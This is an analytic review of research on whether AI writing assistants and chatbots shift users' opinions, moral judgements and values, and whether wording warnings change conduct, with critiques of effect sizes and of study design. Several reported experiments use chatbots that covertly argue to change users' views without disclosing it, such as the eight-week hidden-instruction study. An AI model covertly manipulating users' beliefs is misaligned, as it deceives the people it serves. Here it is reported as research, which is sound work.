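The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people with weak or unclear attitudes work out what they think by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. This process involves no discomfort. A person with no firm view on testing might read their finished essay and conclude that they must be in favour.

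In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, so they are the easiest to recall when the writer answers the survey question a few minutes later. This can happen without the writer feeling any conflict or drawing any conclusion about themselves.

*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) suggests that the two processes may each operate in different cases. Psychologists had people commit themselves to a position and gave some of them something else to blame for any discomfort they felt. Within that group, people who had endorsed a position they found unacceptable kept their old attitude, as dissonance theory predicts, because they could blame their discomfort on something else. Those who had endorsed a position they found tolerable changed their attitude anyway, which fits self-perception better. Most interviewees in Bhat and colleagues' study accepted only suggestions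 they could broadly agree with, so they seem closer to the people who endorsed a tolerable position. One noticed that they had drifted from a neutral stance and was fine with it, which suggests little discomfort.

The largest recent test is Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In 39 laboratories, 4,898 participants wrote either about a neutral topic or in favour of a policy that students would normally oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminded some of those defending the policy that they were free to refuse, and told others to begin without this reminder. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their views more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

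Writing for the unpopular policy shifted attitudes compared with writing the neutral essay, but people who had been reminded of their freedom shifted no more than the others (d = −0.03). This is also hard to explain with self-perception theory, since people should infer little about their own opinions from an essay they were ordered to write. Biased scanning fits the result because people think of the arguments in either case.

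The result does not rule out dissonance. People who were told to begin without the reminder still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.5 for those who got it, so some of them may have felt responsible for the essay. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses this and other possible reasons for the failure. Sleegers also argued in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of the essay itself "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory", but biased scanning also predicts that effect.

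Nobody has yet run an experiment on writing assistants that distinguishes between the three explanations. The table lists some changes to the existing design that could, along with the result expected under each explanation.

| Change to the experiment | Cognitive dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give writers something else to blame for any discomfort | Shift shrinks or disappears | Shift remains | Shift remains |
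| Recruit only people with no settled view | Little shift | Large shift | Some shift |
| Show the suggestions as they appeared to another writer, but let people only read | No shift | No shift | Some shift |
| Ask for arguments on the other side just before the survey | Shift mostly remains | Shift mostly remains | Shift shrinks |

Biased scanning seems the best fit for the results so far. It can explain why people who accepted no suggestions still changed their views, since they had read the arguments. It can also explain why warnings failed, because knowing that an assistant is biased does not bring the missing arguments to mind. But it can explain the weaker effect of the fixed list only if people dwell more on suggestions that interrupt them, which the interviews make plausible but can't prove.

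How long a writing tool affects someone's values may depend on why the writer's beliefs shift. If the shift comes only from which arguments are freshest in memory, it might fade once the writer thinks about something else, but it might last longer if people draw conclusions about what kind of person they are.

### How far this carries over to everyday tools

Researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know whether such influence was possible at all, and said that most real products would express less definite opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found unplanned shifts in ordinary models, but whether such leanings can change beliefs is a separate question. However, the experiments used models that are now several generations old. If people take fluent writing as a sign of expertise, current models may be more persuasive than GPT-3 was.

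Each participant also used the assistant only once and answered the survey soon afterwards, so neither study can show whether the change lasts. With daily use, as in email, the effect could grow, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions.

The participants had little at stake, since they were paid to write for strangers on a subject someone else had chosen. The manager in the valve example knows the customer, has a sale to protect, and may have decided what to do before opening the email program. Suggestions would probably have less influence on that decision than on an essay about fracking. They might have more influence on how the manager justifies the decision, or on smaller choices the manager hasn't thought about, such as how firmly to treat the engineer.

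Most of the questions were about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. One suggestion from the later study, quoted in Science News, was that the death penalty should be illegal "because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment". A participant who hadn't considered this argument might move a point on the scale and still believe that some murderers deserve to die. Views on the death penalty are closer to moral values than views on standardised testing are, but a single yes-or-no scale can't separate the moral part of an opinion from the legal or practical part.

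The three studies also have three authors in common, Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman, and share much of their design. The large samples and preregistration make a chance result unlikely, but a replication by an unconnected group, using a different interface, would be more useful than another experiment of the same kind.

The main difficulty in applying these experiments to a tool that flags ethically doubtful wording is that they tested suggested text. A purple line under "old man" interrupts the writer and prompts them to consider whether they agree, but it offers no argument to adopt and elaborate. A flag with a note that the customer may be misled about the valve does contain an argument. But the manager reads the note without writing it, which makes it closer to the fixed list than to live suggestions, so it may affect belief less. It could also backfire, because a manager who resents the flag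 might respond as the two annoyed interviewees did and start thinking of reasons to leave the test out.

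## Do such changes last, and do they reach moral values?

People's judgements of particular acts can stay changed for at least two weeks after they discuss those acts with a chatbot that takes a side. It is much less clear that their general values change. In one experiment that measured values directly, the shift in values disappeared by the end of the next task. In a separate experiment, eight weeks of brief, covert arguments in everyday chats barely changed people's opinion of a policy.

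### Opinions, judgements and values

An opinion here concerns a public question, such as whether the law should force manufacturers to disclose every failed test. A judgement concerns a single act, such as leaving the failed test out of the valve summary. A value is a priority that applies across many situations, such as caring more about honesty than about getting ahead. Judgements, like opinions, can change while values stay the same, for instance when someone learns that the test equipment was faulty.

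Researchers usually measure opinions by asking how far people agree with a statement, and judgements by asking how wrong an act is. Values are harder to measure because most people say honesty, success and family are all important. A questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz therefore describes 57 imaginary people, each of whom cares about a particular thing, and asks respondents how much each one is like them. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings to show what matters more to that person and what matters less.

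People's answers to moral questions drift a little even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that judgements of acts in moral dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires, and that when people changed their minds, it was hard to explain the change by new reasons they had thought of. A study of lasting influence therefore needs a good control group to separate influence from ordinary drift.

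### Early experiments on moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT's answers sometimes supported and sometimes opposed sacrificing one person to save five. They showed American adults one answer each, then asked about a similar dilemma. In one version, pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of those who had read the argument for the sacrifice, 63% thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who had read the argument against.

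Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, so many of them underestimated its influence. The analysis covers only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who afterwards correctly identified their adviser and the advice. It may therefore overstate the effect on people who read less carefully.

The team then tested whether the arguments mattered. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 people considered the bridge case after reading ChatGPT's advice with or without reasons. With reasons, 70% approved of pushing after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any way out of it.

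This suggests that a bare verdict, such as a flag, can affect a judgement as much as a reasoned one. But few sentences in an email pose a dilemma as hard as the bridge case, and people may be less open to advice when they already know what they think. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but did not affect every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

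### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Krügel and colleagues asked for judgements straight after the advice, so their results can't show whether the influence lasted. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, for two weeks. Participants saw eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

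After each rating, participants had a five-minute chat with a chatbot. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without admitting it, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a chatbot made small talk on topics such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

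| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper calls these effects large, with d between about 0.7 and 1.6 just after the chat and above 1 at the follow-up. The ratings moved half a point towards leniency on a nine-point scale. This shift looks larger in standard deviations partly because the researchers had selected ratings above 5, which vary less than a full set of ratings would. Half a point is about 0.4 standard deviations when divided by the wider spread of the small-talk ratings. The paper also says that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance.

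A more serious problem is regression to the mean. Any single rating is partly chance, so an unusually high or low first rating tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. The small-talk average can't show this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out.

When people judge the same moral dilemmas about a week apart, their two ratings correlate at roughly 0.66, so a rating that starts two points above the average would end up, on average, only 1.3 points above it. The people who returned had first ratings averaging 6.06, so without any persuasion, ratings that began at 7.48 would drift to about 7.0, and those that began at 3.19 to about 4.2. The follow-up ratings were 6.81 and 4.67, which means drift could account for most of the change in both directions. This is only a rough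 illustration, because the correlation comes from different dilemmas and a different scale.

Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplementary analysis that splits the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed reliably during the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did change. The immediate effect therefore remains, though it is barely significant for leniency (p = 0.045). Some of the effect may come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, which the small-talk group did not do.

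The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the follow-up, high ratings in the small-talk group had also fallen (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed roughly where they were, which the researchers took as proof of lasting persuasion. But the small-talk ratings may instead have been catching up. The paper doesn't report the test that would settle this, which is to compare the total change from first rating to follow-up with the change in small-talk ratings that began equally high or low.

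The experiment also did not measure values, despite the paper's title. Participants rated the same eight acts each time, so the results don't show whether someone who became more lenient about the manager would also be more lenient about a judge who favours a friend. There was no lasting overall effect even on their views about punishing those same acts.

### Better evidence that moral judgements can stay changed

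In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the regression problem by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots, whatever their starting views. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing, and the other from consequences. Each of the 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed all of them with their chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

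In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better overall outcome, and in the other half it would not. Someone who rejects harm in both halves is following a rule, while someone who accepts it only in the first half is weighing consequences. Comparing a person's answers across the two halves gives a separate score for each way of thinking.

Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequences score, both in the directions their chatbots favored. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. This is stronger evidence of persistence than Teng and colleagues provide, though participants had discussed the same 20 dilemmas at length and may simply have remembered their answers.

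In a second experiment with 274 people, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots affected views on subjects they had not discussed. Participants rated 11 policies, including compulsory vaccination and government surveillance. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores tended to show less support for ten of the policies. The consequences-based chatbot had no comparable indirect effect. This hints that a moral outlook can carry over from dilemmas to politics, but participants rated the policies in the same session, and the link between scores and policy views is only a correlation.

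In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly, using parts of Schwartz's questionnaire. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text.

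Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, mainly success and status, relative to concern for others and for tradition. Compared with the readers, they had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale built from six-point ratings. They spent about six minutes on the third dilemma without AI, and after that the difference was close to zero.

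The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain some of the shift. Either way, the chatbots seem to have changed which values people were thinking about rather than the values they held. A tool that pushed one value every day might have a more lasting effect, but this experiment can't show that.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

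The longest experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested an opinion. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks they used it for whatever they liked, and earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

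Some participants used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of that group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

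The researchers measured opinions by averaging answers to three questions: whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Eight weeks of covert argument moved this average by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the $1,500 question had been a referendum, the covert arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21.

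The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned it.

The arguments that did appear were also weak, with the relevant sentences totaling about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never received an argument raises the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

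Timing may have widened the gap, because people answered the questions right after the open conversation, while the covert arguments could be weeks old. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. This pattern fits an influence that fades quickly, although these people were not a random group.

The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. A pilot on the same service gives some idea of how such effects fade. For about a week, the chatbot either defended social media's effect on mental health or gave both sides. The difference in opinion between the two groups was 0.17 standard deviations at the time, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, no longer distinguishable from zero. Changes in confidence may last about as long.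 *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

### Which experiment is closer to a daily writing tool?

Velez and colleagues' experiment is closer to the use of default writing tools in most respects. Its participants were busy with their own tasks, and the persuasion was a sentence or two shown alongside those tasks. Teng and colleagues' participants spent five minutes discussing one act with a chatbot set up only to change their rating of it, which is far longer than anyone spends on a writing tool's purple underline.

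The main difference is how often the persuasion appears. A chatbot can persuade only when a relevant subject comes up, but a writing tool can check every sentence. At the rate of ten flags a month used in the earlier worked example, a user would see about 18 in eight weeks, whereas the covert group averaged between two and three conversations that mentioned basic income. A flag is also harder to ignore than a passing remark about economics because it concerns something the user has just written.

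More exposure might not increase the effect much. In the covert group, the people whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up either. But comparing about two conversations with one is weak evidence about hundreds of flags over several years. A default moral flag would probably change users' opinions very little in its first few months, but its effect on their values over a longer period is unknown.

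### What a decisive trial would need

A decisive trial would randomly give people one of three versions of the same writing tool: one with moral flags, one with equally frequent flags about clarity, and one with neither. Comparing the moral and clarity groups would show whether any effect came from the moral content or just from the interruptions. The trial should run for at least a year, use people's real writing, and record which flags each person saw and how they responded.

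The surveys should seem unconnected to the tool and cover opinions, judgements and values separately. The judgements should concern acts that the tool has never flagged. A change in those judgements would suggest that people had absorbed a general standard rather than learned which phrases to avoid. Researchers should repeat the surveys several months after switching the flags off.

Such a trial would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 1,600 people per group. Detecting a difference as small as the one Velez and colleagues found takes about 13,600 per group, though measuring everyone's views beforehand would reduce both numbers. Few universities could recruit that many people for a year, but a software company could run the trial by switching the feature on for randomly chosen customers first.

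## Do warnings about wording change how people behave?

When a warning appears before they send a hurtful message, some people soften or withdraw it and may write slightly fewer such messages afterwards, but most send it anyway. The best evidence comes from Twitter (now X), where the harm lay mostly in the words themselves. Reminders about ethics have a much poorer record of preventing misconduct outside the text, such as hiding a failed valve test.

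### Twitter's test on 219,000 people

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested a message that appeared when someone pressed "Reply" after writing a tweet that an algorithm rated as probably offensive. The message showed users their own words and asked whether they wanted to review them. They could then send, edit or delete the tweet. As with a flag in a writing tool, the warning came before anyone else had read the text, and users could override it with a click.

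Twitter's trial covered only English-language replies to other people, and its algorithm looked for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. Before the trial, five annotators labelled each of 1,929 tweets the algorithm had picked out, and in 95% of cases a majority judged the tweet toxic. Users therefore had less reason to dismiss the warning as a mistake than the Google Docs users warned about "landlord".

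People entered the experiment the first time they wrote an eligible reply between 26 February and 8 April 2021. Twitter randomly assigned 109,501 of them to see the prompt, at most twice a day, and 109,551 never to see it. Of every 100 prompted tweets, people sent 69 unchanged, revised 22 and cancelled 9.

Revising a tweet often did not improve it. The researchers compared the original and final wording of 100 edited tweets and found that 37 had become milder. Another 23 had not changed in any meaningful way, and in 18 the writer had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. If those proportions hold for the 22 revised tweets, about eight of them became milder.

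| Outcome | Out of 100 prompted tweets |
|---|---:|
| Sent unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Revised and milder | 8 |
| Opened for editing, but no real change | 5 |
| Revised only to disguise a swear word | 4 |
| Revised in another way, just as offensive | 4 |
| Revised and more offensive | 1 |

So users cancelled or softened about 17 in 100 prompted tweets. Yet prompted users sent only 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group over the six weeks, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20. The difference seems to be small mainly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Prompted users saw about 1.9 prompts each, partly because of the daily limit. Cancelling or softening a sixth of those tweets would remove about 0.3 offensive replies per person, which is most of the difference between the groups. The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt does not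 seem to have discouraged people from joining conversations.

The rest of the difference may come from a change in what people wrote later. *Reconsidering Tweets* reports that 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second eligible tweet, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20%, but its own counts, 8,232 people against 9,450, give 12.9%.) These counts cover tweets before any editing, so they point to a change in habits.

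The habit might be consideration for others, or it might be avoiding words that trigger the prompt. The experiment can't show which, because the same algorithm triggered the prompts and measured the results. If the algorithm missed a disguised insult, it would have counted the insult as an improvement.

Replies to prompted tweets are some evidence that the tone really changed. Of the replies from people outside the experiment, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group (p = 0.02). These people had seen no prompt, so they had no reason to disguise their language. The difference is small, though, and the prompted group's figure leaves out replies that cancelled tweets would have received, which might have been the angriest.

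The prompt also became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of tweets at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. At the first prompt, people who went on to write many offensive tweets were about as likely to revise or cancel as people who wrote only one. A flag in a word processor could appear far more often than twice a day, so it might lose its effect faster. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and no outside team has repeated the experiment on the same scale.

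### Prompts on Nextdoor and Wikipedia

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has used similar prompts for years. Its *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods* (2019) said that one in five people who saw the "Kindness Reminder" edited their comment, "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". A 20% drop would require almost every edit to remove the negativity, unless many other people abandoned their comments. On Twitter, only about a third of edits made a tweet milder.

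Nextdoor now also runs a seasonal reminder for heated posts about fireworks. *Our Fireworks Reminder Ran at Twice the Scale This Year* (2026) reports that neighbours saw it 37,283 times between 18 June and 7 July 2026, and that 19.5% edited their post, compared with 19.2% in 2025. The steady rate suggests that people in general have not tired of the reminder, but Nextdoor gives no data on individuals who saw it repeatedly. It also reports no control group and no comparison of the wording before and after, and some people would have edited anyway. If the edits were like those on Twitter, about 7% of the posts became milder.

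Wikipedia's Tone Check is closer to a flag in a writing tool. It asks inexperienced contributors to reconsider promotional or otherwise non-neutral wording before they publish. According to the *Tone Check* project page, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, built it because 56% of new-content edits by newcomers and junior contributors contained at least one word from a list of promotional terms, and other editors undid 22% of those edits.

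A randomised trial of Tone Check began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. The Wikimedia Foundation's plan, *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, defined success as an increase in edits that were free of biased language and were not undone within 48 hours. If the language became less biased but other editors undid more of the edits, the team would pause the rollout and find out why. Few companies distinguish between better wording and better text in this way. The Foundation has since turned Tone Check on by default at its partner wikis, which under its own rules implies that the trial went reasonably well.

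General appeals to behave well seem to do less than a message about a particular sentence. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 Americans one of seven messages, or none, before they used an imitation of Facebook. The messages asked people, for example, to consider what others would approve of or to let their negative emotions cool. None significantly reduced likes, comments and shares on harmful posts, though several increased activity on harmless ones. In another experiment, *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), two versions of a social network designed to encourage curiosity slightly lowered the toxicity of people's posts, which was already low.

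Newer prompts can also suggest better wording. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model held back political comments that did not show intellectual humility, meaning openness to being wrong, and suggested revisions. Participants could post the original, the model's version or something in between. Because the model both flagged comments and suggested revisions, a humbler comment might mean that the participant had reconsidered, or only that they had accepted convenient wording.

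Seeing less offensive content does not seem to make people write more politely. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor with 100,000 users each. In the second, an algorithm hid offensive posts from half the users and cut their views of such posts by 95%. Over 60 days, those users wrote as many offensive posts and comments as the other half. This weakens the idea that a writing tool could improve people's manners just by removing rude language from what they read. A prompt is different because it flags a particular message to its writer as a possible problem.

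### Do moral reminders make people more honest?

Writing an insult is itself the offence, but the valve email is mainly a plan to deceive a customer. A flag could prevent the deception only by reminding the manager of a moral standard at the right moment. Two famous studies seemed to show that such reminders work, but neither has held up.

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked 229 students to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, with a chance of earning $10 for each grid they solved. Some could cheat, because they were allowed to tear out their answers and report only a score. In that group, students who had listed books claimed 4.22 solved grids on average, while those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77, slightly fewer than students who had no chance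 to cheat.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment with the original researchers' materials and advice. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more grids on average than those who recalled books, with a plausible range from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original experiment, the Commandments group claimed 1.45 fewer. The reminder worked no better in laboratories with more religious students.

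There was little cheating to prevent in the replication. Students who listed books claimed 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, compared with 1.16 more in 2008. The result is strong evidence against the large effect in the original study, but weaker evidence about people who are strongly tempted to cheat.

In the second study, published in 2012, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top rather than the bottom. The evidence came from two small laboratory experiments and a field experiment in which 13,488 car insurance customers reported their mileage. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

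All five later joined two colleagues to retest the claim in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by more than 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have made almost impossible. In 2021, Data Colada published evidence from an anonymous team that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

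Kristal and colleagues tested where people sign, not whether making a promise helps, which it sometimes does. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, published in 2024, compared 21 honesty oaths in an online tax game with 21,506 British and American participants. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports a separate set of studies, found that oaths reduced dishonesty slightly on average (d = −0.13), though in one study the oath made people less honest.

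Unlike taking an oath, however, seeing a flag doesn't commit a person to anything. The manager also has a sale to protect and probably already knows that the customer would want to hear about the test, so a reminder adds little.

### Do new words bring new attitudes?

Even if a flag does not stop a particular act, a lasting change in vocabulary might alter how people think. This can be tested in Sweden, where a gender-neutral pronoun, *hen*, came into wide use alongside *han* (he) and *hon* (she). *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (Tavits and Pérez, 2019) reports three experiments with 3,393 Swedish adults.

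In the first two experiments, participants wrote three sentences about a drawing of an androgynous figure walking a dog. The researchers randomly assigned each of them one of the three pronouns to use. Participants then continued a story about someone interested in running for political office and gave that person a first name. Those who had used *hen* were more likely to choose a non-male name than those who had used *han*. In the larger experiment, the difference was such that if half of the *han* group chose a non-male name, about 60% of the *hen* group would. *Hon* had an even stronger effect in that experiment.

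People who chose a name that was not male also tended to have more favourable attitudes to women in politics and to gay and transgender people. Tavits and Pérez conclude that the pronoun influenced these attitudes by making men less prominent in people's minds. But they randomly assigned only the pronouns. People chose the names themselves, and someone who already favours women in politics may be more likely to imagine a female candidate, whatever pronoun they have just used.

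Even if the whole chain is causal, the effect is small. Multiplying the effects of its two links in the larger experiment gives a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations in acceptance of gay people. In the third experiment, pronouns affected which names people chose even when they had only 15 seconds to answer. This suggests that people were not choosing names to please the researchers, but the experiment did not measure attitudes. A replication that directly compared the attitudes of the three pronoun groups, ideally some weeks later, would be more convincing.

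Public reaction in Sweden was hostile at first. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* describes a heated and polarised debate after a children's book used *hen* in 2012. According to *What do they mean?*, a review of research on such pronouns, attitudes to the word had become more positive by 2015, so the backlash did not prevent acceptance. Attitudes also changed faster than people's use of the word. But these were attitudes to the word itself, and people with more sexist views used *hen* less, which suggests that attitudes shape vocabulary as well as the reverse.

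Swedes also publicly debated *hen* before most of them accepted it. A writing tool that replaces a word doesn't involve its users in a debate like that, so it would be surprising if their views changed much.

### Clean wording, same conduct

The easiest way round a filter is to change a word's spelling but keep its meaning, as the Twitter users who typed asterisks did. People also invent substitutes, such as "unalive" for "kill" on social media. A company can add each new term to its list, but users can invent another, and a longer list is likely to catch more innocent uses, including ordinary words in some dialects. A large language model can recognise many substitutes from context. It has more trouble with office euphemisms, because "focus the summary on confirmed results" is an honest instruction in one email and a dishonest one in another.

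People can also remove risky wording from what they write without changing what they do. Google's staff training, which came up in the US government's antitrust case over its search engine, included a course called "Communicate with Care". The training discouraged terms such as "market share" and "dominance" and encouraged employees to involve lawyers in sensitive emails. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through contracts that paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine.

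Mehta also wrote that the training had been rather effective, and he was not surprised that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in the earlier case against Microsoft. Google's employees had learned to avoid certain words while the contracts stayed in place. Lawyers often give such advice, partly because a careless phrase can make lawful conduct look bad, and Google gave it to limit legal risk, not to improve ethics. A moral flag would have a different purpose, but a writer who only wants the underline to disappear could also change just the wording.

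### When a flag improves more than the wording

Warnings are most likely to help when the wording itself causes harm. If the manager replaces "old man" with "the engineer", the colleague reads one fewer insult. Warnings are also more likely to help someone who wrote in anger, or didn't notice how a phrase would sound, than someone who has a reason to do what the email describes.

When the harm lies outside the text, a flag probably needs to ask for an action that other people can check. Wikipedia, for example, prompts contributors to add a source. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times as likely to publish an edit that included a source and wasn't undone within 48 hours. Contributors could still cite a useless source, but other editors could see it and undo the edit.

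A similar flag on the valve email would suggest attaching the full test report. The manager could ignore the flag but couldn't clear it by rewording the sentence. If the tool only underlines "leave that test out", the manager can clear the underline by writing "focus the summary on confirmed results" instead. The customer still doesn't learn about the failed test, and anyone who later investigates the valve will find an email that looks like routine editing.

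## Does AI-assisted writing make people's views look more alike?

AI assistance makes people's prose more alike and makes the writers seem more alike to readers. Its effect on the opinions in a text seems to depend on what the writer tells the model. In one large experiment, stances became firmer, while in a much smaller one, more essays took no side. There is little sign so far that people's values are converging, but very few studies have tested this.

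### Style, expressed opinion and held values

Suppose managers at three firms each write an email about a failed valve test. The first wants to hide the result, the second wants to tell the customer at once, and the third wants to repeat the test before deciding. The first writes bluntly, the second rambles, and the third uses many abbreviations.

If all three managers ask the same model for a more professional version of their emails, they may get back the same sentence lengths and polite phrases, which makes the emails less varied in style. If the model also turns each email into a promise to "review the results", the opinions they express become less varied too. The managers may still disagree as much as ever about whether hiding a test is wrong, because that depends on the values they hold.

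Homogenisation can mean a fall in any of these kinds of variety. It is different from a shift in the average. If every writer sounded ten points more confident on some scale, the average would rise but the writers would differ as much as before.

### Firmer, calmer and more alike

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how AI-assisted writers come across. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each of three proposals, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from only the rating, only the bullet points or only the participant's paragraph.

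The researchers asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed it in only 23% of cases, usually very slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own version, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. But the choice had no consequences for them, and they might read an email to a real customer more closely.

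Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 measures without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own text. On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry. It also made them seem better educated, and the odds of a reader placing them in a higher income band were 4.4 times as high.

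Writers also became harder to tell apart, with 22 of the 29 ratings varying less between them. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5. AI added 18.3 points for writers who had seemed among the least confident without it, but only 2.6 for those who had seemed among the most confident. Some of that contrast may be regression to the mean, but this can't explain the fall in the overall spread. The spread may have fallen partly because confident writers were already near the top of the scale.

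AI gave people on opposing sides a similar tone, clear and good-humoured, but made their disagreement look wider. For example, a supporter and an opponent of compulsory vaccination seem further apart if both come across as more extreme.

The three models had much the same effect. On 18 of the twenty 100-point scales, all three shifted readers' impressions significantly in the same direction, and no two models shifted them significantly in opposite directions on any scale. Switching to another company's assistant would therefore probably restore little variety.

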